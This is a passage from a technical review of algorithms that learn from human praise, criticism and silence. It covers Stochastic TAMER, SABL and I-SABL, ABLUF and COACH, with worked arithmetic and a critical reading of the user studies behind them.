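1. The robot takes an action, and the trainer praises or criticises it.
2. The program compares this feedback with the environmental reward for the action. If the trainer has praised an action that the reward marks as poor, the program lowers a "user score".
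3. If the score is below a set threshold, the program turns praise into criticism with probability p. It leaves criticism unchanged.
4. TAMER updates its human reward model with the resulting signal, and the robot takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.
5. If the score stays below the threshold, the program gradually raises p.

Stochastic TAMER randomly alters the feedback, not the robot's choice of action directly. A robot with a stochastic policy might try an action other than the one its model ranks highest, but a Stochastic TAMER robot changes its behaviour only once the altered feedback has changed which action ranks highest.

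Eggers and colleagues do not give the threshold, the starting value of p or the rate at which p rises. They do not say whether p has an upper limit, or whether it falls after the trainer improves. They also do not explain how the program uses the reward to identify a poor action. If every ordinary move carries the same penalty, the reward for a single step cannot distinguish poor moves from good ones. The program would then need an estimate of the action's long-term value, and a program with such an estimate can already choose good actions.

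### The Wumpus World tests

Eggers and colleagues compared Stochastic TAMER with ordinary TAMER in Wumpus World, a grid game in which a robot has to find a treasure while avoiding holes and a monster. A user judged every move. They ran the comparison over ten episodes and measured success by the total environmental reward in each episode.

With 50% positive feedback, Stochastic TAMER earned higher totals overall than ordinary TAMER and reached a positive total in the sixth episode. With 66.67% positive feedback, ordinary TAMER's total never exceeded −18, while Stochastic TAMER's best total was higher but not above 0. With optimal feedback, the two algorithms earned identical totals in every episode, as expected, because a trainer who never praises a poor action keeps a good score and the program never swaps their praise for criticism.

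It is hard to conclude much from these results. Eggers and colleagues mention three trials and three levels of praise, which could mean three runs at each level or only one. They also do not say whether "50% positive" means that half of all feedback was praise or that half of the wrong moves were praised. This matters because, if the user praised half of all moves regardless of quality, the feedback gave no information about which moves were right, and the robot could have improved only by happening to try better ones.

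If the percentages instead refer to wrong moves, ordinary TAMER's failure at 66.67% makes sense. A wrong move would then earn 0.667 − 0.333 = +0.33 on average, more than the 0 initially predicted for an untried move. At 50%, it would earn 0 on average, so the robot would be less likely to keep choosing it.

These tests did not use the feedback from the cute robot study, so they do not show that the algorithm can correct whatever bias a cute face produces. Eggers and colleagues say that time limited the testing and call for a more robust algorithm. No published follow-up appears to have tested Stochastic TAMER.

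### What random swapping does to the signal

Some of the algorithm's effects follow from simple arithmetic. If the program swaps praise with probability p, a trainer with praise rates a and b becomes, from the robot's point of view, a trainer with rates a(1 − p) and b(1 − p). With praise worth +1 and criticism −1, the average feedback is then

right action: 2a(1 − p) − 1

wrong action: 2b(1 − p) − 1.

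The gap between the two averages is 2(a − b)(1 − p). As long as a is larger than b and p is below 1, the right action keeps the higher average. But as p rises, both averages fall and the gap shrinks. The table shows the effect on the example trainer's feedback.

| Probability of swapping praise | Right action | Wrong action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.90 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | +0.71 | +0.08 | 0.63 |
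| 0.2 | +0.52 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | +0.33 | −0.16 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The average for wrong actions drops below 0 once p exceeds 1 − 1/(2b), or about 0.17, while the average for right actions stays above 0 until p reaches 1 − 1/(2a), or about 0.47. Between these values, a robot that starts with predictions of 0 has a reason to abandon wrong actions and stay with right ones. With p above 0.47, right and wrong actions both look worse than untried ones, so the robot will also leave right actions to try alternatives. It can return to the right actions later because they still have the higher average, but it needs more feedback to tell them from wrong ones.

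The published description sets no limit to keep p inside this range. The user score depends on the trainer's original praise, and swapping that praise for criticism does not make the trainer more accurate. Unless the robot soon makes fewer wrong moves, the score may stay low and p may keep rising. At p = 1, every signal is criticism and the robot can learn nothing from the feedback.

Random swapping cannot help when b is equal to or larger than a, because it scales both rates by the same factor.

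Swapping also makes criticism much less informative. With p = 0.2, criticism from the example trainer lowers the probability that an action is right from 50% to 32%, compared with 11% without swapping, because most of the criticism that right actions now receive started as praise. Praise still multiplies the odds that an action is right by about 1.6, because a(1 − p)/(b(1 − p)) is the same as a/b. Overall, the robot needs about 2.3 times as many signals to tell the two actions apart with the same confidence.

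The randomness is unnecessary, however. The program could count every piece of praise as 1 − 2p and leave criticism at −1. With p = 0.2, praise would count as +0.6. A right action would average 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 = +0.52 and a wrong one 0.60 × 0.6 − 0.40 = −0.04, exactly as with random swapping. But the robot could still tell real praise from real criticism, so it would need no more feedback than before to tell the actions apart. Subtracting a constant of about 0.24 from all feedback would also bring wrong actions to −0.04, and would keep the full gap of 0.70. (Someone who knew both praise rates could go further and choose corrected values that are right on average.)

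### How a myopic robot can get stuck in a loop

Eggers and colleagues motivate the algorithm partly by positive circuits, which are loops of behaviour that earn net praise. They write that random criticism lets the robot break out of such a loop. But a loop's total value matters only to agents that add up future reward, which TAMER does not do.

A myopic robot can still go round in circles for another reason. Suppose the robot is in a corridor with the treasure to the right. In cell A, it has learned to move right into cell B, which is correct and earns +0.90 on average. In cell B, it happened to try moving left first. That is wrong, but the trainer praises it often enough to raise that move's prediction above 0, while the prediction for moving right is still 0. The robot therefore keeps going back and forth between A and B because each move has the highest prediction in its cell, even though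 the robot attaches no value to the loop as a whole.

The robot can get out only if its prediction for moving left from B falls below 0. Knox and Stone thought the trainer's criticism was enough for this in many tasks, but they noted that an agent needs another way to explore if the trainer does not know about an action or cannot judge its value. An agent that receives false praise has a similar need for another way to explore.

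The robot may still leave a wrong action by chance. Suppose the model predicts the average of all the feedback an action has received so far, and the robot leaves the action once that average falls below 0. The example trainer criticises a wrong action 40% of the time, so criticism will often outweigh praise early on. The probability that it ever does is 0.40/0.60, or two thirds. In the remaining third of cases, the robot stays with the wrong action forever.

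With p = 0.2, the share of praise in the feedback for a wrong action falls from 60% to 48%, so the robot is certain to leave that action eventually. But the probability that it ever abandons a right action, even temporarily, rises from 5% to 32%. Counting praise as +0.6 without random swaps would also guarantee that the robot leaves the wrong action, but would raise the probability of abandoning a right one only to about 10%.

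These probabilities depend on how the model learns. Knox and Stone used models that give recent feedback more weight, so a short run of criticism could free the robot even after a long period of praise. Generalising between neighbouring cells could help or hurt, since criticism of a move in one cell would also lower the prediction for the same move in neighbouring cells.

A designer could also make the robot try a random action now and then. This would break the loop without putting false criticism into the reward model, although the robot would sometimes make a bad move. In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues made an agent act against its own predictions more often when the trainer's feedback became less frequent. Trainers gave more feedback in response, but the effect on what the agents learned was unclear. Eggers and colleagues compared Stochastic TAMER only with ordinary TAMER, so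 their tests cannot show whether random swapping works better than random actions.

### Using a reward to check the trainer

The most obvious objection to Stochastic TAMER is that it needs an environmental reward, if only to judge the trainer. Knox and Stone designed TAMER for tasks where no one has written a reward, and they wanted the trainer alone to decide what counts as good behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as a method that replaces the task's reward with predicted human feedback. If the program has a reward that can tell good actions from bad ones, the robot could learn from that reward directly.

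Even if the designer wants to keep the trainer, swapping praise at random makes poor use of the reward. To lower the user score, the program has to identify particular actions that the trainer praised wrongly, so it could turn only that praise into criticism. If it caught every case, the example trainer's average for wrong actions would fall from +0.20 to −1, while the average for right actions would stay at +0.90. Stochastic TAMER instead uses this evidence to swap praise at random across all actions, including right ones.

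Still, an agent may learn slowly from an accurate reward. If a robot earns a reward only when it finishes a task, for example, a trainer can guide it there. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone tested eight ways of using both human feedback and the environmental reward. The best combinations performed better than agents that learned from either source alone. A reward may also be hard to obtain. In *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (2025), an agent that also learned from a reward model needed far less of the environmental reward during training.

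For tasks with a sparse but correct reward, there is a more precise way to check feedback. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, introduced an algorithm called REPaIR, which estimates how far to trust the feedback on each action in each state. It records the highest total reward from any episode that included the action, R(s, x), and compares it with the lowest and highest of these records across all actions:

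trust in praise = (R(s, x) − lowest)/(highest − lowest).

Trust in criticism is 1 minus this number. REPaIR keeps feedback with high enough trust, inverts feedback with very low trust and discards the rest. In one version, it kept feedback with a trust of at least 0.35 and inverted feedback with a trust of 0.05 or below.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR in a simulated task in which an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. The agent earned 100 points for stopping at the right arrangement, lost 10 for stopping at a wrong one and lost 1 for every other action. The researchers varied the share of states with correct feedback from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points. They added REPaIR to three existing algorithms, each of which normally needs a fixed setting for how much to trust the trainer. REPaIR did at least as well as most of the fixed settings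 at five of the six levels of feedback quality for two of the algorithms, and at all six levels for the third.

REPaIR is better at detecting mistaken praise for actions that reliably lead to failure than for actions that are merely inefficient. An unnecessary detour can be part of a successful episode and reduce its total by only a few points, so REPaIR would treat praise for it as correct. The experiments also did not test REPaIR with a trainer who generally praises too much, since the simulated errors depended on the state.

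Stochastic TAMER's single score for the whole trainer could be more useful than REPaIR's trust values if the reward is available only during a test. A designer could ask people to judge a robot in a simulator with a known reward, estimate how often they praise wrong actions, and set p from that estimate. The robot could then learn from the same people in a home where no one has programmed a reward. REPaIR's trust values would be of little use in the home because they belong to particular states and actions in the original task. The designer would have to assume that people praise about as freely in the new task as in the test, which might not hold if the robot in the home is cuter.

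A partial reward might penalise a household robot for bumping into furniture and leave the trainer to teach it how to tidy a room. The program could then detect some false praise without a reward that covers the whole task. But this creates a different risk, because the program will count accurate praise as a mistake if the trainer wants something that the reward does not measure or that conflicts with it. A trainer might praise a slow, careful route because a child is asleep nearby, while the reward is highest for the fastest one. Stochastic TAMER would lower this trainer's score and start turning praise into criticism, even though the trainer had praised the behaviour they wanted.

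## SABL and I-SABL: inferring how a trainer uses praise, criticism and silence

Stochastic TAMER needs a programmed reward to find out how a trainer gives feedback. Robert Loftin, Bei Peng and colleagues developed two algorithms that infer the trainer's habits from the feedback itself. Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) treats every response, including silence, as evidence of which action the trainer wants. Inferring SABL (I-SABL) also learns what a particular trainer means by silence.

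*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) takes its main example from dog training. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat can conclude that it did something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, no response means the dog did well.

An agent that gives silence a fixed numerical value cannot make this distinction. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues describe the problem with scoring silence as 0. The agent might keep its action, because 0 is better than −1, or change it, because another action might earn +1.

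### A model of the trainer's responses

In Loftin and colleagues' model, the trainer first judges whether the action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε (epsilon). If the action seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. If the action seems wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise criticises it.

The table gives the probability of each response, with an example in which ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9.

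| Response | Right action | Wrong action | Right, example | Wrong, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) | 0.855 | 0.045 |
| Criticism | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The trainer in this table usually praises right actions and says nothing about wrong ones. Loftin and colleagues call this strategy reward-focused. Such a trainer is about six times as likely to stay silent after a wrong action as after a right one (0.86/0.14). A punishment-focused trainer usually criticizes wrong actions and says nothing about right ones, so silence suggests that the action was right. A balanced trainer responds to most right and wrong actions, and an inactive trainer responds to few of either.

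When the trainer misjudges 5% of actions (ε = 0.05), praise is 19 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, and criticism is 19 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. Both ratios equal (1 − ε)/ε, so they depend only on the trainer's error rate. The trainer's strategy affects only what the learner can infer from silence, which is nothing if the trainer is equally likely to withhold praise and criticism (μ⁺ = μ⁻).

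### How SABL learns

Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms with a game in which a cartoon dog guards a field. Every two seconds, a rat appears at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog runs up, down, left or right. The trainer must teach the dog to run towards the rat. The dog's move does not affect where the next rat appears, and nothing in the program specifies that neighbouring points call for the same move.

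For each of the 12 points, SABL stores the probability that each move is the one the trainer wants. All four moves start at 25%. After each response, SABL updates the probability of every move x:

new P(x) ∝ P(response, if x is the right move) × old P(x).

It then rescales the four probabilities to add up to 1, and the next time a rat appears at that point, the dog makes the most probable move.

Suppose the dog runs left and SABL knows the reward-focused strategy in the table. Praise would raise the probability that left is right from 25% to 86%, and criticism would lower it to 2%. Silence would lower it to 5% and raise the probability of each other move to 32%, so the dog would try a different move next time.

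SABL uses only the trainer's last response to each move, so a trainer who presses the wrong key can correct the mistake by pressing the right one straight away.

SABL's weakness is that the designer has to specify μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. If they specify a balanced strategy, SABL ignores silence and learns only from praise and criticism. The result is worse if they specify a punishment-focused strategy for a reward-focused trainer. When the dog wrongly runs left and the trainer stays silent, the estimated probability that left is correct rises from 25% to 67%. The dog runs left again, the trainer usually stays silent again, and the probability keeps rising.

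### How I-SABL works out what silence means

I-SABL learns the trainer's strategy from the points where the right move is already fairly clear, so the strategy doesn't have to be specified. If a trainer has usually praised the right moves and ignored the alternatives, silence probably means a move is wrong. I-SABL can then apply this inference to points where the trainer has given little feedback.

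Identifying the trainer's strategy requires knowing the right moves, but the program infers those moves partly from the trainer's silences, and interpreting the silences requires knowing the strategy. I-SABL therefore uses expectation maximisation, a standard statistical method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other.

1. The program starts with a random guess of the right move at each point.
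2. It considers every combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ between 0 and 1, and gives more weight to combinations that better explain all the feedback so far, assuming that the guess is correct.
3. It uses these weights to calculate what silence means, and then picks a new best move for each point.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the moves stop changing.

The program runs this loop after every move the dog makes. In step 3, it picks the move with the highest score:

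score = α × (praise − criticism) + β × silences.

The three counts are the numbers of times the trainer has responded to that move in each way. After dividing out a factor common to both weights, α is ln((1 − ε)/ε), and β is the weighted average, over the possible strategies, of

ln[P(silence after a right action)/P(silence after a wrong action)].

If the feedback clearly indicates the reward-focused strategy in the table, β/α is about −0.62, so each silence counts about 62% as much as a criticism. The ratio is +0.62 for a trainer with μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped, and 0 for a balanced trainer.

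Loftin and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to treating feedback as a numerical reward. The rule still adds up numbers, with +1 for praise and −1 for criticism. The new element is a value for silence, which the program estimates separately for each trainer.

### Which strategies people use

Loftin and colleagues ran two studies with volunteers recruited from a university and two online communities of dog trainers. They called a trainer's strategy reward-focused if the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and fewer than half of the wrong ones, and used the same cutoffs to define the other strategies. The 105 people who finished at least one training session produced 227 sessions, of which 125 were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive.

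These numbers probably overstate how common the reward-focused strategy is, because one of the two communities was a Facebook group about positive-reinforcement training. In the first study, people with more experience training dogs were more likely to use a reward-focused strategy, and the relationship was statistically significant. The second study couldn't test this relationship properly because only four participants had no experience.

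Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, behaved differently. In the first three of eight studies there, 86% of 519 sessions were balanced and only 11% were reward-focused. Loftin and colleagues offered these workers a bonus if the agent got at least 90% of its moves right, which may have encouraged them to give as much feedback as possible. The researchers also left out sessions in which the agent learned fewer than half of the moves. This may have removed more reward-focused sessions than balanced ones, because some agents ran the version of SABL that ignores silence, which learns slowly from reward-focused trainers.

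The same three studies tested whether people are more reluctant to criticise an agent that looks like an animal. The agent appeared as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

| Agent | Sessions | Balanced | Reward-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 178 | 85% | 14% |
| Robot | 213 | 88% | 10% |
| Snake | 76 | 84% | 9% |
| Arrow | 52 | 83% | 12% |

Loftin and colleagues found no significant difference between the dog and the robot (p > 0.21) or between the snake and the arrow. They report p = 0.10 for the second comparison, although the counts are so similar that one would expect a value close to 1. People with no experience training dogs seemed more likely to use the reward-focused strategy with the dog than with the robot. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these people felt empathy for the dog, but call the evidence weak. Like the study of cute robot faces, these experiments leave open whether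 an agent's appearance affects how people judge it.

A dog's cry of pain may affect how people train it more than its appearance does. In two of the later studies, the dog cried out when the trainer criticised it, and 17 of 71 sessions (24%) were reward-focused. In the comparison groups with a silent dog, 30 of 230 (13%) were. Loftin and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared the studies separately, so their conclusion that the cry influenced people's strategies is too strong. The pooled difference is large enough to test again, but some people contributed several sessions, and nobody could check whether participants had their speakers on.

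### How well the algorithms learned from people

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that counted praise as +1 and criticism as −1, then chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, like the 2009 version of TAMER, and the other counted it as 0. The dog learned the right move for all 12 points in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% with the numerical learners. SABL also needed significantly fewer moves to learn all 12.

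However, this result does not show that interpreting silence helps, because SABL assumed a balanced strategy in this study and so ignored silence too. With this assumption, SABL subtracts the number of criticisms from the number of praises. If the trainer responds only once to each move, it will usually make the same choices as a learner that averages the responses and skips silence. SABL more likely did better because the numerical learners added up all the responses to a move, while SABL used only the last. A trainer who pressed the praise key several times, by mistake or out of enthusiasm, would have affected the numerical learners much more.

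The second study is better evidence that silence is useful, because it compared I-SABL with SABL, and both handle repeated key presses in the same way. I-SABL learned all the right moves in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23% (p < 0.01). The two learned the first half and the first three quarters of the moves about equally fast, and I-SABL did better only after that. This makes sense, because I-SABL needs some praise and criticism before it can infer what silence means.

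SABL did much worse than in the first study, probably because more of the participants were dog trainers who preferred a reward-focused strategy. These participants were ideal for I-SABL. I-SABL's advantage over SABL would probably have been smaller on Mechanical Turk, where most people gave feedback on both right and wrong actions.

### Simulated trainers and a longer task

Loftin and colleagues then used simulated trainers, whose strategies they could set exactly. In tasks like the dog game, with up to 20 situations and four actions, I-SABL learned about as fast as SABL from balanced trainers. Its advantage over SABL grew as the difference between μ⁺ and μ⁻ increased.

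They also tested a sequential task, in which each move affects where the agent is next. The agent had to cross a 15 by 15 grid to one of 48 possible goals, and might also have to avoid one or both of two kinds of obstacle. This gave 192 possible target policies. The program worked out the best moves for each policy in advance, then used the trainer's responses to decide which one the trainer had in mind. I-SABL also considered three possible training strategies.

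The table shows the average number of steps the program took to identify the right policy. "Failed" means it did not do so in most runs.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed | 51 |

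When the trainer was not balanced, assuming a balanced strategy more than doubled the learning time, and assuming the opposite strategy usually prevented learning. I-SABL, which had to infer the strategy, did nearly as well as if it had known it, except perhaps with punishment-focused trainers.

I-SABL needed an average of about 15 criticisms or praises from punishment-focused trainers, compared with 54 from reward-focused ones. As the agent improves, a punishment-focused trainer has less to criticise and is silent more often, which I-SABL correctly interprets as approval.

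The simulated trainers followed exactly the model that the algorithms assume, so these results show how the algorithms perform when that model is right. The method also requires listing every policy the trainer might want, which is practical for 192 policies but not for most real tasks.

### Why SABL does not correct false praise

SABL and I-SABL can learn from a trainer who avoids criticism by staying silent, but they are poorly suited to one who praises wrong actions. Their model uses the same error rate for both kinds of mistake, so it cannot represent a trainer who mistakes wrong actions for right ones more often than right ones for wrong.

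The example trainer praises 95% of right actions and 60% of wrong ones. A trainer who responds to every action at these rates does not fit the model, because without silence the model gives a = 1 − ε and b = ε. Those two rates must add up to 1, but this trainer's add up to 1.55. The model can reproduce both rates, taken as shares of the actions that get a response, only if the trainer stays silent after at least 63% of wrong actions. In that case, ε is about 0.22.

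If the example trainer is never silent, SABL and I-SABL both subtract the number of criticisms from the number of praises. Like a simple TAMER agent, they can then get stuck on a wrong action they happened to try first. Changing ε doesn't help, because it changes the weights of praise and criticism by the same factor, while this trainer's rare criticism should count for much more than their praise.

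Trainers in the dog game rarely made mistakes. Loftin and colleagues estimated an average error rate of 8.5% in the volunteer studies and 3.4% in the first Mechanical Turk study, but did not report false praise and false criticism separately. Some participants said they had mixed up the keys or responded too late. In this game, anyone can see whether the dog ran towards the rat. Trainers would probably give more false praise in tasks where the right action is less obvious.

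The model also assumes that a trainer's strategy stays the same. In the first volunteer study, people used the same strategy in both halves of 85% of sessions, and the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. One participant ignored the dog's mistakes while it was new to the task, then punished them once it had learned. Another kept ignoring wrong moves but, as the dog improved, began to reward right ones only at random. In both cases silence became less negative over time, and I-SABL would miss the change because it uses one pair of values for the whole session. The model also leaves out how the agent's current behaviour affects people's judgement of its next action, although *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* found such an effect.

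### Allowing for praise of actions that are nearly right

He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, relax the assumption that, apart from occasional errors, a trainer praises only the best action. They argue that people often aren't sure which action is best and will praise anything close to it. Someone choosing a lamp's brightness, for instance, may be happy with several neighbouring settings.

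In their model, praise becomes less likely and criticism more likely as the distance d between the agent's action and the preferred one increases:

P(praise) = m₊ × exp(−d²/2σ²)

P(criticism) = m₋ × [1 − 0.99 × exp(−d²/2σ²)].

Here m₊ and m₋ are the trainer's highest probabilities of praising and criticising, and σ (sigma) measures how tolerant the trainer is. The trainer stays silent with any remaining probability. The factor 0.99 leaves a small chance of criticism even for the preferred action.

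This allows false praise to be much more common than false criticism. Suppose σ = 1 and m₊ = m₋. When the trainer isn't silent, they praise the preferred action about 99% of the time, an action one step away about 60% of the time, and an action two steps away about 14% of the time. This trainer praises actions one step away about as often as the example trainer praises wrong actions.

ABLUF (Adaptive Bayesian Learning with Uncertain Feedback), an algorithm by He and colleagues, alternates between two calculations. It first keeps σ fixed and uses expectation maximisation, much as I-SABL does, to estimate the preferred action in each situation while averaging over possible values of m₊ and m₋. It then keeps those actions fixed and adjusts σ to match how quickly praise falls off with distance from the preferred action. For example, if the trainer praises the preferred action 90% of the time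 and a neighbouring one 50% of the time, the ratio is 0.56, which gives a σ of about 0.92. This step doesn't need m₊, which cancels out of the ratio.

Xu He and colleagues tested ABLUF with 40 trainers in a new version of the dog game. The dog ran to one of six positions along an edge and was more likely to catch a rat if it was close to where the rat appeared. The rat's position varied at random, so the best choice could fail and a slightly wrong one could succeed. ABLUF caught more rats per step, finished in fewer steps and ended closer to the best policy than I-SABL or UCB, a standard algorithm that favours actions whose average feedback is high or still uncertain. All the differences were significant (p < 0.01).

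In a second study, 40 students taught a lamp which of ten brightness levels they preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. They also tried setting the brightness directly.

| Method | Steps per situation | Discomfort per situation |
|---|---|---|
| ABLUF | 5.96 | 13.33 |
| Setting the level directly | 7.85 | 17.75 |
| I-SABL | 8.21 | 23.22 |
| UCB | 14.72 | 40.48 |

He and colleagues measured discomfort as the sum of the squared distances between each level tried and the final one. Setting the level directly took longer than ABLUF because people often overshot, for example by going from too bright to very dark. Only the students knew which level they preferred, so the researchers had to assume that students had found it when they said they were satisfied. An undemanding student might have stopped at a level that was merely good enough.

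Part of ABLUF's advantage over I-SABL must come from using the order of the brightness levels. If the user praises level 6, ABLUF can infer that level 7 is more promising than level 1, while I-SABL treats all the levels as unrelated. Simulations by He and colleagues suggest that estimating the trainer's tolerance also helps. When the true σ was 1, ABLUF generally did better than versions with σ fixed at 0.1 or 3, and only a version given the correct value did better than ABLUF.

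ABLUF also did better than I-SABL and UCB with simulated trainers whose praise and criticism did not follow the curves. He and colleagues chose these trainers' response rates at random, requiring only that the best action be the most likely to get praise and the least likely to get criticism. This result is encouraging for learning from trainers who give a lot of false praise, although the test covered only tasks with four situations and six actions.

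ABLUF cannot be used without modification when actions have no natural order, such as picking up a bowl, opening an oven or turning round. It also assumes that false praise goes to near misses. If a trainer praised a hopeless attempt out of kindness, the algorithm would overestimate σ, making it harder to distinguish good actions from mediocre ones.

### More recent research on silence

Trainers can stay silent for more reasons than SABL's two probabilities can represent. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. In some of the 204 answers, people said they would deliberately hold back because the robot had mastered the task, because they wanted it to explore by itself, or because they had run out of ideas. Silence for the first reason is approval, but silence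 for the other two gives little evidence of whether the robot's last action was right. I-SABL would average all three into one meaning. The participants only described what they would do, so the study can't show how often real trainers hold back for each reason.

Similar questions come up when companies use feedback from the users of language models. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that a user copies a response only if they like it and take the trouble to copy it. As in SABL, the lack of a signal may therefore mean that the user disliked the response or didn't bother to act.

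In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to estimate the share of satisfactory responses when dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating. They simulated such ratings for a public set of language-model responses, of which 62% were good according to GPT-4's scores. A simple average of the ratings gave an estimate of 26%. With little prior information, a model that separately estimated how often satisfied and dissatisfied users left ratings on each topic gave 30%.

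The model failed because it has to estimate three quantities (the quality of the responses and the two response rates) from only two numbers per topic, the amount of feedback and the share that is positive. I-SABL has more information because it encounters the same situations repeatedly and assumes that exactly one action in each is right.

When Morandi and Viswanathan gave the model rough information about how often each group responds, its estimate rose to 55%. The simulated users never gave the wrong rating, so this test doesn't show how the model handles false praise. Wrong information about response rates could make the estimate less accurate. In a test where satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the informed model was off by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the simple average.

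## COACH: treating feedback as relative to current behaviour

TAMER, SABL and ABLUF do not account for the possibility that people judge an action relative to what the agent usually does. If people do judge this way, some praise that looks excessive accurately reflects the agent's progress.

James MacGlashan, Mark Ho and colleagues tested this idea in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* and based an algorithm on it, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). Unusually, a positive offset in the trainer's feedback has no effect on COACH on average if the agent samples its actions from a stochastic policy.

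### How earlier behaviour changes a trainer's judgement

Mechanical Turk participants taught a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

The researchers programmed the dog's routes in advance, so it did not actually learn. In the first two episodes, depending on the group, the dog crossed the green cells, took a detour that avoided them but was longer than necessary, or took the best route. In the third and last episode, every dog took the detour. The researchers also told participants beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The table shows how participants judged the first step of the detour in the last episode.

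| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (crossed the green cells) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (took the same detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (took the best route) | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants who had seen bad behaviour gave significantly higher feedback than either other group (p < 0.01). The evidence that their average feedback was above zero is weaker. The one-tailed test gave a p-value just under 0.05, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.09.

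The detour was wrong given the trainers' goal, so praise for it was false praise. The praise was still useful because the dog had stopped doing something worse, so praise for improvement may explain some of the surplus of positive feedback that Thomaz and colleagues saw early in Sophie's training. It explains less about the eight Tetris trainers whose agents remained very poor, since those agents had made little progress to praise.

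### The advantage of an action

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state:

A(s, x) = Q(s, x) − V(s).

Q(s, x) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action x in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over all actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each one.

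Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +1, so a trainer would praise it. Once the agent nearly always takes the best one, the middle action's advantage is about −1, so the trainer would criticise it. The best action's advantage shrinks to 0 as the agent adopts it, which fits the observation that trainers give less praise once an agent has learned.

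The dog experiment fits this model only in part. A dog that always takes the detour is doing what it usually does, so the advantage is 0, yet participants in that group gave average feedback of −18.3. The model also predicts that the dog that had behaved well would receive the harshest feedback, but it did not. Participants seem to have compared the dog's behaviour with the route they wanted as well as with its past behaviour.

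The advantage always averages 0 over the actions the agent actually takes, so it cannot by itself explain why praise outweighs criticism either. Praise can still outweigh criticism if the trainer cannot express how good or bad an action was. Suppose an agent chooses the right action 80% of the time, and that action is worth 1 more than the alternative. The right action has an advantage of +0.2 and the wrong one −0.8, which average to 0 at those frequencies. But if the trainer has only a praise key (+1) and a criticism key (−1), the average feedback is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. A trainer who is slow to notice that the agent has improved would also give too much praise, by comparing its actions with its earlier, worse behaviour.

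### How COACH learns

Unlike TAMER, COACH does not predict feedback. It uses each signal to change the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, x)/π(s, x).

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, α is the learning rate, f is the feedback and π(s, x) is the probability of the action the agent took. The gradient ∇π(s, x) gives the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, x) makes the change larger for rare actions, which compensates for the agent seldom trying them. Praise makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged.

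This is a policy-gradient method, and a standard theorem says when it improves the agent's expected discounted reward until it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The agent must sample its actions from its policy and visit states as often as the discounted objective requires. The average feedback must also satisfy

average f = Q(s, x) − v(s),

where v(s) can be any amount that does not depend on the action. If v(s) equals V(s), the feedback is the advantage. But v(s) could also include a trainer's offset, even one that is larger in some states than in others. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer cannot see the agent's policy and has to estimate it from what the agent does.

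Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, point out that COACH does not discount later updates. If a trainer gives the task's immediate rewards as feedback, COACH therefore behaves as though the discount factor γ were 1. In their example, one path yields about 14 in the long run and another yields 10 almost at once. The quick path is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH would still learn the slow one. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges when the feedback is the immediate reward, the advantage, or 1 for right actions and 0 for wrong ones. The proof for the last case assumes that the feedback goes on forever, so it does not cover tasks in which positive feedback stops when the agent reaches the goal.

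### Why an offset cancels

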